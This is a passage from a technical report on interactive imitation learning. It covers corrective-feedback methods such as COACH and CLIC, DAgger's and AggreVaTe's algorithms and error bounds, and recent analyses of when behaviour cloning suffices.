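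People also respond late. *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* (Celemin, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) describes how COACH uses TAMER's method to handle this delay, replacing φ(s) in both updates with a weighted sum of the features from recent time steps. Each step's weight is the probability that a person's reaction takes the time elapsed since that step.

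### Tests of COACH

In Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's own tests on four control problems, COACH learned faster and performed better in the end than autonomous reinforcement learning and other interactive methods. It also did better than people who tried to control the systems themselves. This last result is the most important one in favor of corrections because it shows that a teacher can improve a skill without being able to perform it.

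Celemin and colleagues compared corrections with further demonstrations in a letter-writing task. Five people each gave a simulated robot arm five demonstrations of each of six letters. They then improved the result either by giving five more demonstrations or by pressing keys to push the robot's pen left, right, up or down during five attempts. Corrections cut the error by 79.83%, and the extra demonstrations by about 40%. A single attempt with corrections cut the error by 73%. The task suited this kind of advice well, because the teachers could see the reference letter while they corrected and only had to notice which side of the line the pen was on.

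COACH's weakness is that the designer has to set its features by hand. Perez Dattari, Celemin and colleagues replaced these features with a neural network in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies Based on Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The resulting system, D-COACH, learned a car-racing game and a pole-balancing task faster than deep reinforcement learning did.

Wout and colleagues instead used Gaussian processes, which estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Their Gaussian Process Coach sets the size of a correction by adding two uncertainties, one about the right action in the state and one about how the teacher would respond to the learner's action there. When the teacher keeps pushing in one direction, the learner reaches actions the teacher has not yet corrected, where the second uncertainty is high, so the corrections are large. They shrink if the learner goes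 back and forth, because it returns to actions the teacher has already corrected.

Researchers compared Gaussian Process Coach with COACH on a pendulum, a pole-balancing task and a lunar lander. A simulated teacher corrected 5% of the actions and gave the wrong direction 0%, 10% or 20% of the time. On the pendulum, Gaussian Process Coach learned faster, but both methods reached similar final performance. On pole balancing, Gaussian Process Coach did better at every error rate. On the lander, COACH learned almost nothing, but its features there depended on 24 numbers that the researchers had been unable to set well by hand, so this result is not evidence against how COACH uses corrections.

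Four people then trained both learners without knowing which was which, and made two recorded runs with each on every task. The lander result was the same, but on the other two tasks both methods reached the maximum score and no longer differed. Wout and colleagues noticed that people, unlike the program, sent several corrections in a row when one had too little effect. Tests with simulated teachers can therefore make a method look more fragile than it is with people.

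### Old corrections, and sets in place of targets

The target that COACH constructs goes out of date as the learner improves, unlike a label that names the right action. When the robot steered at 0° and the teacher asked for more, the target was 10°. If the learner stores this target and trains on it again after the robot has learned to steer at 20°, the old correction pulls the steering back towards 10°, so methods based on COACH often keep only recent corrections.

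But the teacher's original statement, that the angle should be more than 0°, is still true. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation as the basis for CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections). In its simplest form, CLIC turns a correction into the set of all actions closer to the target than to the action the learner took. In the example, these are the angles above 5°. If the robot later steers at 30° and the teacher asks for less, the target is 20° and the new set contains the angles below 25°. Together the two corrections leave the range from 5° to 25°, and neither pulls a robot steering at 20° away from that angle.

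CLIC uses the any-label loss, −log π(Â|s), but takes the set Â from a correction instead of from good and bad marks. When an action has several dimensions, limiting Â to half of the action space gives the learner little information, so CLIC narrows Â to a cone around the direction the teacher gave.

Li and colleagues prove that for a single state with one connected region of best actions, the sets eventually contain only best actions if three conditions hold. The learner must keep some probability on whatever actions remain, the teacher must have some chance of correcting every action that isn't one of the best, and each set must contain at least one best action. The third condition is easy to break. For example, if the best angle were 3°, the first correction above would have excluded it, so the assumed error e has to be small.

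On four simulated manipulation tasks with a program as the teacher, CLIC succeeded in 95% of trials when the teacher gave exact actions. A method that treats each action as an exact target succeeded in 96%. When the teacher gave only directions, CLIC succeeded in 93% of trials and D-COACH in 39%, while the exact-target method almost never succeeded.

The sets explain only part of the 54-point gap between CLIC and D-COACH, because the CLIC learner that scored 93% also had a more flexible policy, which can represent several separate good actions in one state. With a simple policy that outputs one action plus fixed noise, CLIC averaged 65%, and on one of the four tasks it did worse than D-COACH (7% against 24%).

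*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses sets of acceptable actions, but for robots that plan several steps at once. The teacher intervenes by taking over and supplying whole actions. The method accepts any action within a certain distance of the teacher's, and that distance is larger when the learner's own action was further from the teacher's. The learner can therefore infer from its rejected action how much precision the state requires, which ordinary imitation ignores.

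### Whether people would rather correct or evaluate

Celemin and colleagues review earlier studies that found people prefer explaining how to do or improve a task to rating how good an action was. The people who taught the robot cook Sophie fit this pattern, since they used a reward button to point out what to pick up next.

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) measured the burden of teaching by critique and by naming a direction. They had 24 people train two learners to rescue an injured person from a maze with a radiation leak. One learner took spoken praise and criticism. The other took the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". It kept moving in the named direction for several steps, and did the same whenever it returned to those places, unless the teacher changed the advice.

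Participants gave about the same number of inputs to the learner that took directions as to the one that took critique, but training with directions took less time and the learner collected more reward. Participants also rated the learner that took directions as less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. In simulations, a learner that received directions 20% of the time outperformed one that received critique 98% of the time.

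The study does not isolate the effect of label type, because the two learners also differed in how they responded to feedback. The first weighed praise and criticism as evidence, while the second obeyed immediately. In interviews and questionnaires from the same project, frustration depended largely on whether people felt powerless and whether the learner acted on their words immediately. People may therefore have preferred the second learner partly because it obeyed. A learner that dropped an action as soon as its teacher called it bad might have annoyed them less than the first learner did.

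### A teacher who only knows that it was wrong

The count of verdicts assumes that naming the right action takes the teacher no more effort than judging one. Judging often takes less, as *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes for advice to agents and *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) notes for classification with many possible labels. With ten actions and an untrained learner, naming is no longer worthwhile if it takes more than 5.5 times as much effort as a verdict. If the teacher doesn't know which action is right, naming one is a guess, which could do more harm than a reliable verdict of "wrong".

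For continuous actions, it is often enough for a teacher to give the direction of the correction, which takes little more effort than judging the action good or bad. Someone who sees a robot drift off the road usually also sees which way it drifted. Li and colleagues trained a robot arm to catch a swinging ball, a movement too fast for their teachers to demonstrate with the available controls. The teachers corrected the arm's motion and the timing of the grip one at a time. By the end, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and on the first attempt 40% of the time.

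A teacher's directions don't have to be accurate. In simulation, CLIC still succeeded in 88% of trials when every correction pointed 45° away from the best direction, although the corrections had the right length. Teachers can also switch between forms of advice. In a pouring task, the teacher took control of the bottle for the first 15 attempts, when the robot knew nothing, and then gave directions for fine adjustments. The success rate reached 90% by attempt 41.

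Asking for "more" or "less" does not work for every task. A unit's ten targets have no order, so the teacher can only name a target or reject one. Sometimes the actions do have an order, but the teacher cannot tell which direction is better. Celemin and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to swing a heavy ball into a cup and is too weak to do it in one toss. Few people could say how many swings it needs, which is one reason the researchers combined COACH with a search guided by reward.

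## Labelling the states the learner itself reaches

A corrective label is useful only if the learner later reaches the state it describes, or one like it. Behaviour cloning has labels only for the states the teacher visited, and a good teacher rarely visits the states that follow a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot learns to drive down a corridor from recordings of a teacher who always keeps to the middle. A small steering error takes the robot towards the wall, where it has no examples to copy. It is then more likely to make another error, which takes it even further from anything in the recordings. DAgger addresses this problem, which is called compounding error.

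### What a 1% error rate can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst-case cost of cloning grows with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps in a run (the horizon), and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. Let J be a policy's total expected cost, so lower is better. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the average chance that it picks a different action from the teacher in the states the teacher visits.

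Over T steps along the teacher's path, the learner makes Tε errors on average, so the chance of at least one is at most Tε. After the first error it may be in unfamiliar states, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every step that remains, which adds at most T. Multiplying the two gives

```
J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε
```

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can be as high as 100. No policy can have a total cost above 100 in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing for a learner that copies its teacher correctly 99% of the time.

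The square reflects a real growth in errors, not just a loose proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it sees the correct previous item, but afterwards it relies on its own last prediction. By the formula quoted in the paper, a 1% error rate in training leads to about 29 errors in a sequence of 100.

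### DAgger, line by line

DAgger is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed in the same paper. In slightly expanded form, it runs as follows, with π̂ᵢ standing for the learner's policy in round i:

```
1  D ← empty dataset;  π̂₁ ← any policy
2  for i = 1 to N:
3      πᵢ ← teacher acts with probability βᵢ, otherwise π̂ᵢ acts
4      run πᵢ for T steps, one or more times
5      Dᵢ ← every state visited, with the teacher's action for it
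6      D ← D and Dᵢ together
7      π̂ᵢ₊₁ ← policy trained on all of D
8  return the π̂ᵢ that does best in validation
```

In line 3, the teacher and learner share control. Usually β₁ = 1, so the teacher has full control in the first round and the learner's first training is ordinary behaviour cloning. The simplest version then sets β to 0, which gives the learner full control. Another option is to reduce β gradually, for example by halving it each round, because an early policy makes many mistakes that lead to states a better policy would never reach. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

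In line 5, the teacher labels every state, including those where the learner was in control. If the robot drifts towards the right-hand wall, the teacher labels that state "steer left", even though the robot carried straight on. Lines 6 and 7 add the new labels to the old ones and retrain on everything, so the robot learns to recover near the wall without forgetting how to drive in the middle. Line 8 selects the best policy, which isn't necessarily the last one.

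### Learning without regret

Each retraining changes the learner's behaviour, and so changes the states it will reach next. It is not obvious that this process ever stabilises. Ross and colleagues analyse it as online learning, in which the learner must choose a policy in each round before observing that round's states, and then incurs the policy's average loss on them.

The learner's regret is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the single policy that does best on those rounds in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whichever states turn up. Line 7 is a known algorithm called Follow-the-Leader, which in each round picks the policy that best fits all the data so far. It is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that the loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the policy's parameters. This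 holds for the regularised linear models in the paper's experiments, but generally not for neural networks.

Suppose that some policy in the learner's class fits the labels from all N rounds with an average error of ε. Since the regret is small, the learner's own average error over the rounds is close to ε. In the simple version with β = 0, each round's error is measured on the states that the current policy reached, so at least one policy in the series has an error of about ε or less on its own states. Cloning has no such guarantee, because it controls errors only on the teacher's states.

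### From few errors to low cost

How much these errors cost depends on how easily the teacher could repair them. Let Q\*(s,a) be the cost-to-go of taking action a in state s if the teacher acts from then on. The recovery cost, u, is the largest possible value of

```
Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a*)
```

where a\* is the teacher's action and s is any state the learner can reach. If the robot takes a wrong exit and the teacher needs two extra steps to get back on the route, that error has a recovery cost of 2.

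The proof compares a series of hybrid runs. In hybrid t, the learner acts for the first t steps and the teacher acts for the rest. Hybrid 0 is the teacher alone, and hybrid T is the learner alone. The difference between them is the sum of the differences between neighbours:

```
J(learner) − J(teacher) = sum over t = 1 … T of [ J(hybrid t) − J(hybrid t−1) ]
```

Hybrids t and t−1 differ only in who acts at step t. Before that step the learner is in control in both, so both reach step t in the same states with the same probabilities. After it, the teacher is in control in both. If learner and teacher would choose the same action at step t, the costs are equal. If not, the difference is at most u. The expected difference is therefore at most u times the learner's error rate at step t, measured on the learner's own states. Adding up all T steps gives

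```
J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε
```

With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 2, compared with 100 for cloning.

The complete theorem for DAgger adds a constant and holds only after enough rounds. With unlimited runs per round, the required number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. With only a few runs per round, it grows as u²T², which is 40,000 in this example before any constant factor. A finer analysis may lower this figure, and in the paper's experiments 20 rounds were enough for clear gains. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why the method works than for predicting how long training will take.

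### What the guarantee assumes

The comparison between 100 and 2 uses the same ε for both methods, which makes DAgger look better. For cloning, ε is the error on the teacher's states. For DAgger, it is the error on all the states the learner has reached, including those from early rounds, when it performed poorly. These states are more varied and may be harder to fit. If DAgger's ε were 0.05, its bound would be 10 rather than 2.

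The learner's policy class also has to contain a policy that fits the labels. Otherwise, some error will remain however long training continues. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this misspecification error and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. It often arises when the teacher can see more than the learner. If the teacher watches the corridor from above and steers around a box that the robot's camera cannot see, the same camera image will get different labels depending on whether the box is there.

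Another assumption is that the teacher can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. A computer program may do this with no extra effort, but a person may find it hard. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that constant switching between the learner's actions and the teacher's makes the system oscillate, so people struggle to give good corrections. In driving tasks, a teacher who labels without taking control has to steer a vehicle that doesn't respond. Some later variants let the teacher decide when to take over.

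Finally, u has to be small. If the robot can fall down a staircase on its first step, one error may ruin the whole run. Then u is close to T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. If the only penalty is one point for each disagreement with the teacher, u is at most 1. The labels don't indicate which errors are serious, and variants of DAgger that account for the severity of errors address this.

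### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and a reading task. In the first game, Super Tux Kart, a kart races on a track floating in space and can fall off at any point. A person labelled each image with the correct joystick position, and a linear model learned to steer from a shrunken version of the screen. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

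More laps by the teacher did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, picks at random among the policies from different rounds. Its policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger's almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The test used a single track, so it shows that labelling the learner's states can fix the problem but is weak evidence of how often it will.

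In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that used the game's internal state to simulate the consequences of each move. The learner used features of the screen to choose which of four buttons to press. Stages were 4,200 to 4,300 units long on average. DAgger's best version, which halved the teacher's share of control each round, got 3,030 units into a stage on average. The version that gave the learner full control after the first round reached 2,980.

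Cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from well before an obstacle, so its recordings contained no example of what to do right next to one. DAgger filled this gap by having the planner label the states where Mario got stuck during training. When the learner drove alone in early rounds, many of the labels came from the spot where Mario was stuck. Occasional moves by the planner freed him to collect more varied data, which may explain the slight advantage of shared control.

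The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using a dataset of about 6,600 words. A model that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger, which trained on the model's own guesses. The gain is modest because an earlier mistake affects only a small part of the next input. The task also fits DAgger's assumptions unusually well, since the dataset contains the correct letter whatever the model guessed before.

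### The case for plain cloning

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument for interactive imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it greatly overstates how badly cloning performs under conditions that many learners roughly meet. Their version of cloning minimises the log loss, −log π(a\*|s), summed over whole runs.

The older argument multiplies the error rate per step by T to bound the chance that the learner leaves the teacher's path during a run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. For example, a learner might choose from 1,000 deterministic policies, one of which is the teacher's. It watches 1,000 complete runs by the teacher and picks any policy that agrees with all of them.

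A candidate that would depart from the teacher at least once in 1% of runs has a 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, chance of agreeing with all 1,000 recorded runs. Even if all the other candidates were this bad, the chance that any of them agreed with every recorded run would be below 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the learner follows the teacher exactly in more than 99% of runs. When it departs, the extra cost is at most 100, so the average extra cost is at most 1.

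The calculation of the chance of a departure did not use the run length, T. With the same data, the older analysis would put the error rate per step below 1% and bound the extra cost at 100, because it has to allow for a learner that makes one isolated error in every run. But such a policy would almost certainly have disagreed with the first recording, and the learner would have rejected it. The new analysis drops the assumption that the error rate per step stays fixed as runs get longer, since a longer recording gives the learner more chances to rule out a policy that makes scattered errors.

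Foster and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind that also covers learners whose policies are probabilistic. Its constants are larger, and in the example it gives about 8.5 instead of 1. The result that cloning needs no more recorded runs as the horizon grows depends on several conditions:

- The learner's policy class contains the teacher's policy.
- The total reward or cost of a run has a fixed range, as when a run simply succeeds or fails. If every step can cost up to 1, the extra cost grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
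- The policy uses the same parameters at every time step. With a separate policy for each step, there is more to learn as T grows, and the T² growth can return.
- The teacher is deterministic. With a random teacher, the error falls more slowly as recordings accumulate, and if every step has a cost, the number of runs needed can grow as T².

They also prove that interaction cannot do better in general, even if u is only 1. For example, suppose each run has a one in a thousand chance of starting in a basement, where the robot stays until the run ends and each wrong choice adds a penalty of 1. After 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the robot has never been there. If so, it has to guess what the teacher would do, and a wrong guess repeated at every step adds up to a penalty of T. A teacher who will label any state the robot reaches cannot help, because the robot never reached the basement.

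Experiments supported the theory when its conditions held. Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy other networks of the same design on a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that longer runs weren't worth more. The gap between learner and teacher did not grow with the length of the run on these tasks, but it did on a task of closing a string of brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex policy.

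### Where interaction still pays

The proof that interaction cannot help in general measures the teacher's work in complete runs, so a run that the teacher only labels counts the same as one that the teacher performs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead, and proves that interaction beats cloning when the recovery cost is low enough.

Foster and colleagues themselves describe cases in which interaction helps even when the teacher's effort is counted per run. In one, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the right second action is easy to learn whatever the first action was. A cloning learner needs many recordings to imitate the first step, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn to recover at the second. In another, one state reveals which policy the teacher is following. A learner that deliberately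 visits that state can identify the policy at once, but DAgger doesn't seek it out because it never explores to gain information.

The condition that the policy class contains the teacher's policy often fails when a small network has to copy a large one. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) developed OVI, an interactive method for such learners. OVI needs a model that can represent the value of each action under the teacher's policy, and these values can be much simpler than the policy itself. Viano and colleagues prove that this weaker requirement is not enough for learning from recordings alone. In their experiments, OVI did better than both cloning and DAgger, with the largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's. Querying the teacher on the learner's states, as DAgger does, therefore only partly makes up for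 a poor fit.

Labelling the learner's own states can also have an advantage over cloning when the teacher makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the teacher's actions are a mixture of good ones and noise, and that the learner should do as well as the good ones alone. In the worst case, the number of recordings that cloning needs grows exponentially with the horizon. With labels on the learner's own states, the growth is only polynomial. Cloning needs so many recordings because they may rarely show the states that a perfect run would reach late on. If 10% of actions are pure noise, for example, a run of 100 steps without any noise occurs about once in 38,000 attempts. Adam Block is an author of both this paper and the one by Foster and colleagues.

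Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a task that required adding 31 numbers step by step, with a teacher that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step. A learner trained by cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions, while one trained with their method reached perfect accuracy. Standard on-policy distillation, which also trains on the learner's outputs, failed too. Unlike distillation, their method had the learner always take its most probable action, instead of sampling one, when it generated the states to label.

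### When actions are continuous

Both the T² argument and the newer analysis count any action that differs from the teacher's as an error. This makes sense for a choice of exits, but it also counts a robot as wrong for steering at 19.99° when the teacher steers at 20°. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example in which a learner's average distance from the right action shrinks steadily with more data, while its chance of matching the action exactly stays at zero. Its error rate is therefore 1, which makes all these bounds useless, including uTε. That bound therefore could not have guaranteed DAgger's success in Super Tux Kart, where steering was a number.

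Simchowitz and colleagues show that compounding error can return in a worse form in this setting. They construct tasks in which a small disturbance dies out both on its own and under the teacher's control. Yet a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of random noise can have an execution error that grows in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

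The construction uses two systems that respond differently to the same controls, each with its own teacher. Each teacher keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart, so a learner that imitates closely risks applying the wrong teacher's reactions, which amplify every small deviation. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either teacher. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues found no growth in the walking task, which also had continuous actions.

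Some methods reduce accumulated error without interaction. In simulations of the constructed task, policies that chose four or eight actions at a time before observing the state again accumulated much less error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that such chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without control and the chunks are long enough for disturbances to die out.

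Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is unstable without control, no algorithm that learns only from the teacher's ordinary runs can rule out exponential growth in error, so the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the teacher's movements in some runs can be enough, because the recordings then include small deviations and the teacher's responses to them. On a simulated running task, this did about as well as methods that repeatedly query the teacher. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than added noise, because its early policies were so poor that the teacher labelled states of little use to a competent learner.

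## The cost of a mistake, which a label leaves out

A label marks the right action but doesn't show how bad the other actions are. This makes no difference to a learner that can follow every label. A more limited learner has to make some mistakes, and the labels don't help it choose the less serious ones.

Suppose the delivery robot's camera produces the same image in two places. State A is a bend that the robot passes ten times per run. It should go left there, and an error costs 1. State B is a turn beside a glass cabinet, which the robot passes once per run. It should go right there, and an error costs 50. Neither error changes where the robot goes next. Because the robot can't tell the two states apart, it has to behave the same way in both.

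| Policy | Disagreements with the teacher | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Always left (errs in B) | 1 | 50 |
| Always right (errs in A) | 10 | 10 |

A learner that minimises disagreements with the labels will always go left, at a cost of 50, although always going right would cost only 10. More labels won't change this, since ten in every eleven are "left". DAgger's bound also ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The recovery cost u is 50 for both, so the bound on extra cost is 50 for always going left and 500 for always going right.

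Weighting each label by the harm of ignoring it solves the problem. Always going left then has a loss of 50 and always going right has a loss of 10, so the learner goes right.

### Driving off the cliff

A mistake can also make the later labels easier to follow. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a learner that drives near a cliff. If it goes over immediately, the teacher can do nothing more and labels every later state "straight on", which is easy to imitate.

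A learner that drives off a cliff might disagree with the teacher only once in 100 steps, at the edge, while a learner that stays on the road but steers slightly differently at five points disagrees five times. DAgger scores a learner on the states it reaches, so a learner can improve its score by driving off the cliff if the right label is obvious in the states that follow.

### AggreVaTe, step by step

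Ross and Bagnell's remedy is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate). It trains the learner on the teacher's cost-to-go, Q\*(s,a), instead of on the action the teacher chose:

```
1   D ← empty dataset;  π̂₁ ← any policy
2   for i = 1 to N:
3       repeat m times:
4           pick a random step t between 1 and T
5           start a run and let π̂ᵢ act until step t − 1
6           at step t, in state s, try an action a
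7           let the teacher act from step t + 1 to T
8           Q ← total cost from step t onwards
9           add (s, t, a, Q) to D
10      π̂ᵢ₊₁ ← cost-sensitive classifier trained on all of D
11  return the π̂ᵢ that does best in validation
```

As in DAgger, the teacher can share control in line 5 and usually has full control in the first round. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the same handover from learner to teacher for language models.

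On the cliff road, the learner might reach the edge at step 40 and try going straight on. The teacher then takes over, but too late to prevent the fall. If each step after the fall has a cost of 1, the recorded cost is about 60. In another run, the learner tries steering away from the edge, the teacher takes over and drives on safely, and the recorded cost is 0.

A cost-sensitive classifier minimises the total cost of its choices instead of the number of mistakes. Since each run tests only one action, Ross and Bagnell suggest fitting a model that predicts Q from the state, the time and the action. The learner then takes the action with the lowest predicted Q. TAMER chooses actions similarly, but it predicts the teacher's praise, whereas AggreVaTe predicts a measured cost.

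### A bound on regret

With unlimited runs per round and enough rounds of no-regret learning, AggreVaTe finds a policy for which

```
J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε
```

Here ε is the average of Q\*(s,π(s)) − minₐ Q\*(s,a) over the states collected in training, where π is the policy in the learner's class that minimizes this average. The bound no longer includes the recovery cost u because ε already accounts for the cost of each mistake. In the two-state example, the policy that always goes right has a difference of 1 in ten of the eleven steps, so Tε is 10, which equals the policy's cost.

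DAgger's bound depends on an error ε, the rate at which the learner disagrees with the teacher. Some of this error may be unavoidable and harmless. Suppose a teacher tosses a coin to choose between two equally good exits. No policy can match the teacher more than half the time, so DAgger's ε at that junction is at least 0.5. AggreVaTe's ε measures regret in the statistical sense, the loss beyond that of the best possible choice, so it is zero for either exit. This is not the regret that "no-regret" refers to.

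The guarantee needs a no-regret method for cost-sensitive classification, and Ross and Bagnell note that such a method is not always computationally feasible. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) proves that a learner that has to pick one policy from a fixed class in each round sometimes cannot achieve no regret. In the paper's counterexample, the average regret never approaches zero, whether the teacher gives labels or costs.

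### The price of knowing the cost

A run of T = 100 steps gives DAgger a hundred labels, one for each state visited, but gives AggreVaTe only one training example with a measured cost-to-go. Ross and Bagnell therefore consider DAgger more practical in many settings, and suggest training with it first and then refining the result with AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe's disadvantage is smaller for tasks such as parsing a sentence whose correct analysis is known, because a program can often compute the cost-to-go quickly.

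AggreVaTe also needs a known cost function, or at least a way to observe the cost of each run, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's action. Measuring the cost of driving off a cliff requires a real or simulated vehicle to drive off it, unless the teacher can estimate that cost.

Trying actions at random weakens the guarantee further. If the learner does this and predicts costs by regression, the bound becomes

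```
J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + 2·√|A|·T·√ε′
```

where |A| is the number of actions and ε′ is the mean squared error of the best available prediction model, beyond what noise makes unavoidable. The factor √|A| appears because ε′ is an average over all actions, but one badly predicted action is enough to mislead the learner. With ten actions, an average squared error of 0.1 could come from nine perfect predictions and one with a squared error of 1. The factor is about 3.2 for ten actions and 10 for a hundred. Ross and Bagnell suggest choosing more carefully which actions to try, which could reduce the number of runs needed.

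### The road only the teacher can drive

Ross and Bagnell describe a case where AggreVaTe itself fails. Two roads lead to the same goal. The short one is narrow, with cliffs on both sides, and the long one is safe. The teacher can drive the narrow road, but the learner would eventually fall off it with any policy in its class.

Suppose the teacher's cost is 10 on the narrow road and 30 on the long one, and a fall costs 100. AggreVaTe records 10 for turning onto the narrow road, because the teacher drives the rest of the way. It therefore teaches the learner to take that road and fall. Plain labels would lead to the same mistake, because the teacher would label the junction "narrow road". The bound still holds, but ε is large because no available policy can match the teacher's low-cost actions on that road.

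One response is to let the learner finish the run. Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), starts in a state drawn from a chosen distribution, tries an action, and records the learner's cost-to-go. If the learner can already drive the long road, the cost-to-go is now 100 for the narrow road and 30 for the long one, so the learner takes the long one.

This turns the problem into reinforcement learning, with the teacher supplying at most the starting states. The guarantee covers only policies that visit states similar to these. If the starting states all come from the teacher's runs along the narrow road, the learner may never discover the long road.

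*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* tested the choice of starting states with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the teacher's route. Starting from the teacher's states did not work. Of three interactive methods, only the one that started from states on a route open to the learner solved the maze. Those states came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which a designer would not normally have in advance. The methods learned a reward from demonstrations instead of using a known cost.

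Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, combined the two kinds of cost-to-go. In their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), the learner acts until the chosen step. Then either the teacher or the learner finishes the run, each with a probability of 50% in the experiments. They tested it on a parser that works out which word each word in a sentence depends on. These are the percentages of words it got right:

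| Who finishes the run | Optimal teacher | Suboptimal teacher | Teacher that acts arbitrarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Either, 50% each | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The bottom row does not use the teacher, so its spread of 0.7 points suggests how much scores vary by chance. The mixture therefore did about as well as an optimal teacher's cost-to-go, and much better than a bad teacher's. It guarantees that the learner ends up either clearly better than the teacher, or close to the teacher and to a policy that no single change would improve. However, Chang and colleagues also prove that the number of updates needed to reach such a policy can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

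No algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) gives a lower bound for cases where the teacher's policy is outside the learner's policy class. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to find a nearly optimal policy, to either the teacher's cost-to-go or a simulator, grows exponentially with the length of the run.

### Deeply AggreVaTeD

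Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, adapted AggreVaTe to neural networks. Their update has the same form as the reward update at the start of this report, but with the teacher's advantage in place of the learner's:

```
θ ← θ − α · A*(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s),   where A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)
```

V\*(s) is the teacher's expected cost from state s, and the minus sign reflects that a high cost is bad. A\* does not depend on the learner's policy, so it stays correct as the learner improves, unlike the advantages reported to MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH.

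The learner can also surpass its teacher. If taking another action and then following the teacher's policy costs less than the teacher's own choice, A\* is negative and training makes that action more likely. Training on labels would instead teach the learner to copy the teacher's choice.

In simulation, the learner beat its teacher by 25% at balancing a pole, by 5.8% at swinging up a two-link arm and by 5.4% at walking. It reached 97% of the teacher's performance at hopping. On the arm task, an untrained policy almost never earned reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to improve. When the learner received only part of the arm's state, it still reached 92% of the teacher's performance, while reinforcement learning made no progress.

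A harder test was parsing handwritten algebra from images, with only 400 sets of equations. The learner assigned 92% of symbols correctly. The same network scored 81% with behaviour cloning, 83% with cloning followed by reinforcement learning, and 26% with reinforcement learning alone.

These results are stronger evidence that a teacher helps than that cost-to-go works better than labels. Sun and colleagues did not run DAgger on the robot tasks, and DAgger's 83% score in the algebra test came from earlier work with a different kind of model.

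Their theoretical argument uses a binary tree. The learner starts at the root, goes left or right at each level, and receives a random cost at the leaf it reaches. With 20 levels, the tree has about a million states and 524,288 leaves. A learner that sees only the final cost gets information about only one leaf per run. If it can query an optimal teacher's cost-to-go, it can identify the side with the lower cost at the root and ignore the other half of the tree. Repeating this at each level, it finds the best leaf within 19 runs.

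In general, without the teacher, the total extra cost over N runs grows at least in proportion to √(SN), where S is the number of states. With the teacher's exact cost-to-go, it grows only in proportion to log S. If the teacher's answers are noisy but correct on average, the extra cost also grows with N, but it still grows with S only as a power of log S.

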